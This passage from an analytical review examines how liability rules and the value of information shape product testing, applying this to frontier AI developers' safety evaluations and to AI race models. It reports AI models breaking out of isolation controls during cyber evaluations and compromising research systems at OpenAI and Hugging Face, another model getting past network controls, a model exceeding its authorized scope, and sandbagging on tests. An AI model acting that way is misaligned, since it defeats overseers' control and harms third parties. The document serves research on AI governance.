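Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2012) studied limited liability and attention in a simpler setting, where a person tries to match an unknown quantity and loses more the further off she is. Gemmi explains that limited liability there changes how much she learns but not what she does with a given piece of information. She therefore learns less when others bear part of the loss. In the launch model, the cap also changes which test results would lead the firm to launch, so lowering the cap can increase the firm's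 demand for a test.

Limited liability can affect what people learn about as well as how much. Suppose an investor hires an analyst to research a risky asset and choose between it and a familiar one. She cannot see what he studies, and the least she can pay him is nothing. The best contract she can offer then pays him nothing if the return is below a certain level, and a rising amount above it. He earns the same from a poor return as from a disastrous one, so he makes no effort to tell them apart. An investor who did her own research would study the whole range of returns. As a result, the analyst chooses some assets with a high chance of a disastrous return, even though he is rational.

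The owners of a firm with capped liability have a reason to learn how likely an accident is, but no reason to pay for a study of how far the harm would exceed the cap.

### When the law punishes knowledge

Even free information can hurt a firm if courts or customers react to what the firm knows. A firm that expects this may prefer not to know the risks.

Poggi and Strulovici begin with a California case in which, as they describe it, a court in 2019 made the paint maker Sherwin-Williams pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint sold before the product was banned in 1978. The court reasoned, in essence, that the paint makers knew of the danger or should have known. A firm that is liable only for dangers it knew about has a reason not to test for them, but avoiding the test does not help if the firm is equally liable for what it should have known.

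For example, the eager firm from the launch model initially puts the risk at 0.09, and a free test will change this to 0.05 or 0.13 with equal probability. Suppose courts make the firm pay 100 after an accident only if a recorded test had shown a risk above 0.01. If it launches without testing, it never pays and earns 10. If it tests, either result exposes it to liability, so it launches only at 0.05, where it expects to earn 5. Testing therefore earns it 2.5 on average, which is 7.5 less than launching untested, though the test would save society 60. If courts also made the firm pay for accidents with untested products, launching without a test would earn it only 1 on average, so it would test.

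Shavell's 1992 paper compared several such rules. Under what Bajtelsmit and Thistle call "actual information" negligence, the court asks whether the injurer took proper care given what it knew. An ignorant injurer only has to take the care appropriate for an average danger, so learning more may leave it worse off. Under a "complete" negligence rule, failing to find out is itself negligent. This gives injurers a stronger reason to learn, but the court has to establish whether they were informed. The court still cannot take more than A from a firm with capped liability, so a firm with very few assets may not find a costly test worthwhile.

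A duty to publish test results lets customers see what firms know, but it can similarly discourage firms from testing. Suppose customers will pay 10 for an untested product, 14 for one that a test has shown to be safe and 6 for one that a test has shown to be dangerous. The two results are equally likely, and the test costs 1. If the seller may hide a bad result, and customers assume that a silent seller has not tested, it can expect a price of 12, or 11 after paying for the test, so it tests. If it must publish, it can expect a price of only 10, or 9 after paying for the test, so it does not test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) examine this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. The example would stop working if customers learned that most sellers test, because they would then treat silence as a sign of a bad result.

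### Better evidence and too much caution

Evidence that a court can check may also make people too careful. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) studies someone who must decide whether to go ahead with a risky project, such as a doctor considering a treatment. She has one piece of evidence that a court could later verify, like a test result, and one that it could not, like her impression of the patient. Some decision-makers want to go ahead only with projects that are likely to succeed, while others are biased and want to go ahead with any project. If a project fails, the court sees only the verifiable evidence and tries to punish the biased ones.

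Lawmakers, who choose the maximum punishment, want it high enough to stop a biased person from going ahead when the test result and her own judgment are both unfavorable. But they also want an unbiased person to go ahead when the test result is unfavorable and her own judgment is favorable enough to outweigh it. If the punishment is too high, she will follow the test to avoid being punished.

A more precise test makes it harder for punishment to restrain biased people without also deterring unbiased people from worthwhile projects. A bad result then implies a higher chance of failure, so both groups have more reason to fear punishment. Unbiased people also dislike the failure itself, so their willingness to go ahead falls faster. At some level of precision, no punishment can restrain the biased group without deterring the unbiased one.

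With the parameter values that Kuvalekar and colleagues use for a graph of welfare, this happens when the test is right 75% of the time. Each success is worth 1 and each failure costs 1. Under the best available law, society's expected gain from each decision drops from 0.51 just below 75% to 0.47 just above it. Their formulas imply that the test has to be right about 80% of the time before the expected gain returns to 0.51. A large enough improvement in the test therefore helps, and better unverifiable information never does harm.

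The loss in this model comes from abandoning good projects, whereas the usual mistake of a firm with capped liability is going ahead with bad ones. The model also doesn't depend on limited assets, because lawmakers choose the maximum punishment. The evidence arrives without anyone having to look for it, so the paper does not show that people would avoid a better test. It does suggest why an unbiased expert might prefer to keep her evidence informal if a bad result on the record would make it too risky to act on her own good judgment.

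### Liability and AI developers

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of having to compensate victims can discourage companies that build the most advanced AI systems from investigating the harm they may cause and from telling anyone about it. Every kind of compensatory liability has this effect to some extent, in any industry. He finds it especially troubling for AI because most of the leading expertise is inside the companies, and outsiders depend on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons.

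According to Ramakrishnan, the problem is worse under negligence in one respect and under strict liability in another. When a firm tests its product under a negligence rule, the test can produce proof that the firm knew of a danger. Fault is irrelevant under strict liability, but the firm's research may help victims show that its product caused their injuries.

Liability can also give developers reasons to test. Ramakrishnan applies Shavell's comparison of negligence and strict liability to harm large enough to bankrupt a developer. Under negligence, a company lawyer can tell managers that following best practices for testing may save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument, because such harm would bankrupt the firm whether or not it had tested.

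Skipping tests can hurt a company in court as well. The complaint in a suit over a teenager's suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A developer that expects juries to hold such decisions against it has a reason to complete the usual tests, but less reason to look for dangers no one else has thought of. A jury is unlikely to blame it for missing them, and its own findings could be used to show what it knew. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks properly.

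## Do AI developers and their evaluations fit these models?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, run before its developer decides whether to train it further or release it. In the launch model, the developer is the firm and the evaluation is its signal. Whether evaluations protect the public depends on how much of the damage from a catastrophe the developer would pay for, what it would do without the test, whether dangerous abilities also bring in money, and how strong a good result is as evidence of safety. Developers can also release a system with safeguards or to a limited set of users, an option that the simplest launch model leaves out.

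### Could a developer pay for a catastrophe?

Trout asked whether frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for $20 billion. He chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere might well go bankrupt, because most of their value lies in software, reputation and staff, which victims could not easily collect. Anthropic and OpenAI might raise the money from investors, unless the liability scared them away. He thought xAI was better placed to pay, partly because Elon Musk backed it. But limited liability would normally protect Musk's own fortune, so it would help victims only if he chose to put more money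 into the company.

Trout used figures from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $300 billion and Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). A $20 billion judgment would probably no longer ruin either company.

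But $20 billion is small compared with the damage from the catastrophes that developers discuss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also considers new biological weapons that could kill millions. If courts valued each life at $10 million, one million deaths would cost $10 trillion, and a developer able to pay $200 billion would cover 2% of that. By the condition derived earlier (A/H < b/B), it would be too willing to take the risk if it collected more than 2% of the benefit. It might also have much less than $200 billion left, because a valuation of $1.4 trillion mostly reflects hopes of future profit, which a catastrophe could destroy. A rich developer could pay for ordinary accidents in full, but the cap is likely to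 bind for the largest harms.

Trout thinks other problems matter more than judgment-proofness, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the weak reward for safety research that rivals can copy. He expects that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. His reason is that the standard model counts only a firm's present assets and ignores its future profits and whatever its leaders value besides money. This is a fair objection to relying on the launch model alone. But Trout bases his test on what insurers could pay rather than on how much harm an AI system could do, so it doesn't show how a developer would behave if it had to pay for $10 trillion of harm.

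Even a company that could pay damages may avoid liability if nobody can trace the harm to it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The victim may never learn that the attacker used AI.

Schwarcz and Wolff also discuss California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. The act limits financial penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.1% of a billion-dollar loss. But the limit applies only to the state's penalties under the act, not to the compensation that victims can win in an ordinary lawsuit, so SB 53 does not by itself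 cap a developer's liability at $1 million.

Insurance could raise the cap, but existing policies mostly cover smaller losses. Trout reports that brokers expect these policies to pay for most of the accidents AI has caused so far, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI. For catastrophes, he considers it all but certain that policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single error, so if the limit is $5 million and a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays no more than $5 million in total.

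Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that wider insurance would make developers much safer. Cyber insurers have little data on past incidents and assess customers mainly by questionnaire, so they usually base premiums on a company's revenue or industry instead of its precautions. After an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. An insurer that can't tell a careful AI developer from a careless one can't charge the careless one more, so it would put less pressure on a developer than a well-informed lender puts on a borrower.

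### What would the developer do without the test?

A developer's written policy is some evidence of its default, but the two can differ. A company may forbid the release of untested models but be so eager to launch that it would drop the rule if no test existed, in which case its real default is to launch.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, can conclude that the model is below both thresholds and recommend no further action. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must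 have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it has committed to halt development until it has specified them.

For these dangers, then, developers go ahead with a model unless a test finds a problem. They resemble the eager firm, whose first test could change its decision only by making it withdraw.

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to withholding a model until someone had shown it to be safe. From October 2024, the company required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below its danger thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. A footnote made an exception to this commitment, allowing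 the company to lower its protections if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic changed course in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. It argues that a developer that paused while others continued could lose its influence without making the world safer. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match the model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant rivals can make such arguments, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A later version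 of the policy, effective July 8, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

These changes move Anthropic's stated default toward launching. Its evaluations may therefore be less likely to leave things worse than no evaluation would, but only because the company may now launch some models without strong evidence of safety. This is no reason to prefer the new policy, because under a genuine rule to hold models back, a weak test can at worst let through models that a developer without the rule would have launched anyway.

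The change at first mainly worried Williams and Freund because it made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. They later viewed it more favorably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because Anthropic now publishes overall assessments of risk. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could trigger very costly protections or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Strict requirements triggered by bad results can thus give a developer a reason to interpret its evaluations generously, even if no court ever sees them.

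OpenAI has moved in the other direction since the summer of 2026. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally, the document would be a "safety case", the kind of structured argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before it moved from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

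If OpenAI really would hold a model at each stage until it passed review, the company is now more like the hesitant firm, and a weak review could do harm by allowing a model into wider use.

### When the dangerous ability is the product

The launch model assumes that the firm already knows what a product will earn and learns only about its risk. An evaluation of an AI's cyber skills provides information about both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in software, while the same capabilities can help criminals steal passwords and carry out attacks. OpenAI also sells this ability. Its *Safety* page lists a product announcement of November 5, 2026 for GPT-6 Cyber, described as an advance in cybersecurity agents. A high score on a hacking test may therefore indicate both greater risk and higher earnings.

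This can reverse the usual response to bad news, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an accident causes harm of 1,000 and the developer pays 100 of it. A model is equally likely to be weak or strong at hacking, and society's gain equals the developer's before any harm is subtracted.

| What the evaluation shows | Gain before harm | Risk of harm | Developer expects | Society expects |
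|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at hacking | 1 | 0.03 | −2 | −29 |
| Strong at hacking | 7 | 0.06 | +1 | −53 |
| No evaluation | 4 | 0.045 | −0.5 | −41 |

Without an evaluation, the developer holds the model back. With one, it releases the model only if it is strong at hacking, and therefore more dangerous. Society loses 26.5 on average. Learning that the model is strong at hacking doubles the developer's expected liability from 3 to 6, but raises its expected revenue by 6. If the strong model earned less than 6, the developer would hold it back with or without the evaluation. This derivation applies the earlier condition on dangerous but profitable designs to a developer that learns about danger and profit together.

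A riskier AI system isn't always more profitable. One that invents facts or ignores instructions is also harder to sell, so learning of such a fault usually gives the developer two reasons to delay release. Trout observes that competition encourages developers to fix frequent faults that annoy customers but does much less to make them prepare for rare disasters. Biological knowledge falls between these cases. It could help people find cures as well as make weapons, but a developer can refuse the most dangerous requests and still keep most of its ordinary customers.

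### What a passed evaluation proves

An evaluation can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting the model to do it. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing time or different software tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to measure a capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what users might achieve later. It tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests and gives them the best tools available, but it cannot try every approach.

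This resembles the earlier test that catches some dangerous products and never flags safe ones. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and evaluations catch four out of five dangerous models. A model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the possible harm were 10,000 times the benefit, society's cut-off would be 0.01%, and evaluations would have to catch about 99.8% of dangerous models for a pass to justify a launch. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the share of dangerous models that current evaluations would miss.

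This difficulty is already affecting decisions. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before its new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) reported on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy defined the threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

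Outside testers have often had too little time and access to do better. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that developers often let testers send questions to a model and read its answers but not examine its inner workings, and gave them days instead of weeks. Apollo Research, a testing organization, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access would help testers find dangerous capabilities they now miss and avoid false alarms. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that more access could expose a developer's secrets and take up staff time, but they argue that safeguards from other industries could deal with much of this.

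OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) more access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what they are studying. This should help them miss fewer dangers, but they can still test only for dangers they have thought of. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its framework requires it either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability.

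Evaluations can also cause harm directly. During cyber evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026, models running with reduced safeguards broke through the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Good's proof of the value of free information does not cover such cases, because the test itself created a danger and some of the harm fell on a company that had no part in the decision to run it.

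### Safeguards instead of a yes or no

After an unfavorable evaluation, a developer can filter dangerous requests, check who its customers are, monitor what the model does, or limit access to some features. It will add such safeguards if they reduce its expected liability by more than they cost, including lost sales. As with other forms of care, the effect of a test depends on whether the developer would have used the safeguards without the test.

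Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 to both its developer and society. The test is equally likely to put the risk of harm at 0.01 or 0.09. Safeguards remove nine-tenths of the risk. An accident again causes harm of 1,000, of which the developer pays 100.

| Cost of safeguards | Without the test | If the risk is 0.01 | If the risk is 0.09 | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uses safeguards | Drops them | Uses them | 3 → −0.5 |
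| 5 | Uses none | Uses none | Adds them | −40 → −2 |

Without a test, the developer would use safeguards on every model if they cost little. Testing then harms society, because the developer leaves the safeguards off after a good result. If safeguards cost a lot, the developer would use none without a test, so testing helps society greatly by leading it to add them after a bad result.

OpenAI's framework allows both responses, because staff must add safeguards when a model reaches the High threshold and may recommend no further action when it does not. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly protects against dropping safeguards. For models that reach its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the company commits to keeping its existing filters, access controls and security measures, or replacing them with stronger ones.

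Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The company also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A developer that can stop a model quickly benefits more from bad news, provided that someone notices the problem before it causes harm.

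### Three release decisions

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company normally sells its models to the public, so it would probably have released this one widely if it had not known about that skill. If so, Anthropic held back because of what it learned, as the eager firm did after bad news, although a restricted release still carries some of the risk.

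Anthropic's written policy does not explain the decision. The February version has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that it dropped earlier references to cyber operations. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the policy did not require one. Managers therefore used their own judgment, so a company's written rules may understate how strongly it will respond to a bad result.

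OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra came closer to its published rules. On August 7, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities after recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. By August 18, it had preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and released the model that month, but withheld its strongest cyber features.

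OpenAI was already calling Astra an upcoming model when it announced the August results, so without those results it would most likely have released the full version. This again fits the eager firm, except that OpenAI responded with safeguards rather than a complete withdrawal. OpenAI also acted before it had proof of danger. A developer that treats "we cannot rule it out" as bad news partly makes up for its weak tests, because it no longer takes a failure to find danger as evidence of safety.

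The case also shows how easily a developer can revise its response to bad news. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the threshold. New rules may be better informed, but a company that writes them while a valuable model awaits release has a financial reason to make them easier to meet. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone how much this influenced OpenAI. They also don't know whether the released version's remaining risk was low enough for society.

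The clearest case of a test stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal safety tests. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

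Two features of this case made the withdrawal easier. A model that exceeds its instructions is less useful to customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to repair it. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra profit from a better version. A smaller gain lowers the firm's cut-off. A developer might be less willing to act on the same result if the model were its first product or would put it far ahead of its rivals.

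### Other reasons to hold back

Besides liability, fear of losing customers after a disaster could have influenced these decisions, as could pressure from staff. Trout points out that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 when the board tried to remove Altman. The episode shows how much power employees have, although they were not protesting about a dangerous model.

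Governments were also applying pressure. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He counted the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it said its agreements with outside evaluators supported its commitments under the accord.

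The leaders of these companies may also care about safety for its own sake. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Such a statement is easy to make, and OpenAI's actions are better evidence of their aims. After a model in training got past network controls on September 20, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position. Yet it could also have wanted to avoid a second Hugging Face breach, with the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow. InfoCom adds that Anthropic delayed the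 initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, so not every delay is a response to bad news.

None of these cases can show that limited liability caused a developer's choice. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would also hold back a sufficiently dangerous model, and so would one that cared only about its reputation. To detect the effect of a liability cap, a researcher would need to know the level of risk at which a developer holds back a model, and whether that level changes with the amount the developer could have to pay. The developers have not published the risk estimates and expected profits behind the three decisions. Comparing a startup with Alphabet after similar test results would help a little, but the two also differ in their products, customers, managers and exposure to regulators.

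The choice of cases is also a problem, because withholding a model after a bad result attracts more attention than launching one after a reassuring result. Three well-known acts of restraint are therefore weak evidence of how often evaluations encourage launches. Claude Opus 4.6 may be closer to the worrying case, in which a reassuring evaluation encourages a launch. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the research threshold, the policy then in force would have required a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, on evidence it considered increasingly subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The evaluation helped cause the launch if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back. If Anthropic would have launched regardless, the evaluation at least led it to examine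 the danger.

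## How do competing AI developers respond to news about safety and about each other?

When a developer publishes an evaluation of an AI model, its rivals learn how dangerous such a model is and how far ahead or behind they are. In the launch model, where one firm decides alone, only news about the product could change the firm's decision. In a race, a developer may also take more risk because it learns that a rival is close.

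### A race that is safest when nobody knows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

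In a race between two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points, but it would also cause a disaster in 1% of the races the team would have won anyway. Those are half of all races, so the team would gain nothing.

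If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. A weak team will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting safety and may win by doing so. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just below the leader's safety minus the gap in capability. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to the size of the gap, or keeps full safety if the gap is 1 or more.

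| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, capabilities 1.2 and 1.0 | Chance of disaster, capabilities 1.8 and 0.4 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

The averages come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, and the results for the two pairs come from the same strategies. Public information makes the unequal race safe and the close race much more dangerous. With these values, the increase in danger in the close race is larger than the decrease in the unequal one.

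The teams themselves are worse off when they know more. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if neither knows anything, 0.33 if each knows its own capability, and 0.29 if both know everything. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which covers one person deciding alone, because here each team's information also changes what its rival does.

Whether disaster is more likely with private or public information depends on the model's parameters. If e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Adding teams can make information matter less. With five teams and the original values of µ and e, the chance is 60% with no information and 67% with either private or public information, because so many competitors would cut safety whatever they knew.

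In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now measure their models constantly, so the realistic comparison is between private and public information.

The model also assumes a race with one prize and a definite end. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market later sometimes do better than the first. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to cut safety for speed.

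### What if the loser had something to lose?

The model of this race has no courts and no victims outside the race, so no team has limited liability. Each team cuts safety because it wants to win and ignores the harm a disaster would do to its rival. Information can therefore raise the risk of disaster even when liability isn't capped.

Liability would still change how much the risk rises with better information. Suppose that after a disaster the winner must pay 1, the same amount that success would have been worth. The following results come from solving the two-team race again with this payment, and are not in the paper.

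| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, no payment | Chance of disaster, payment of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 4% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 11% |

More information still makes the race more dangerous, but by much less than before. This calculation holds only if the winner survives the disaster with enough money to pay.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

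In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

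Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states are never safer when each knows only its own capability (private information) than when neither knows any capabilities. Whether it is safer for each state to know its rival's capability as well (public information) depends on m. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, two states that know they are evenly matched gain little from cutting corners, so they stop. But a weak state that knows only its own capability keeps taking risks, even when its rival is so far ahead that the risks are pointless.

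Disclosure may do little harm in decisive races. If the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% in this example, whether information is private or public. Disclosure does more harm when enmity is at its maximum or when capability matters more, as in the table for two teams.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, and the United States learned that it was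 narrowly behind in a race it had not treated as urgent.

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. The Americans were badly wrong about Soviet missiles, while the states in the model are right on average. The missile case is also about how many weapons each side built, not how carefully it built them.

In the main model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but in practice an AI developer that finishes second usually releases its system too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the risk of disaster, both states take less care in the cases with exact solutions, and simulations of the public case show the same result. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it doesn't count the full loss its risks cause. A disaster still hurts both states equally, and neither has limited liability.

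### Rivals who can see each other stop

The teams in these models choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, whereas real developers can slow down if a rival does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that a joint pause would be hard to enforce.

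*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

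The risk at each moment depends only on the more advanced technology, not on the number of active firms. Two firms at the frontier are therefore as dangerous as one, and a firm that stops doesn't reduce the risk until the other stops too.

The main result assumes full transparency, in which each firm instantly sees the other stop and both know that they are rational. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in every equilibrium, the technology then never passes a certain ceiling. If two firms are level and one stops, the other's profits grow at some rate as it keeps going. The ceiling is the point at which the risk of disaster first reaches that rate. At that point, the other firm would stop too. Both firms know this, so either can stop first, confident that the other will follow at once.

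They also prove that at least one firm goes as far as a monopolist would, or further. A monopolist would stop where the risk reaches the growth rate of profits for a firm whose rival has made no progress.

One of their examples shows how far apart these points can be. If time is measured in years, a firm advancing alone from a level position increases its profits at a rate of 80% a year, with 30 percentage points coming from a better product and 50 from taking its rival's business. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The table's first row and right-hand column are calculated from the model.

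| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor under competition | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling under competition | 3.5 | 78% |

Full transparency therefore limits the race but leaves the firms less careful than they would be if they acted together. Together, they would stop once the risk reached 30% a year, because they could not both gain by taking each other's business.

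This model also has no liability rule, and each firm loses everything it has in a disaster. But a judgment-proof firm is in the same position, because it loses only its own value. Neither firm considers the other's lost profits or any harm to the public.

The result might change if each active firm added to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that a firm that stopped would then reduce the risk to its rival, which could encourage the rival to race for longer. This version seems to fit AI developers better when the danger comes from misuse or from accidents inside each company, since each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. The paper's assumption fits better if the danger comes from crossing a single threshold, which the most advanced system might do.

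### Slow news and low trust

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival loses ground during the delay while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. In one example with a constant risk, this can happen when the average delay is more than 15 years. If the news arrives fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though somewhat beyond the ceiling.

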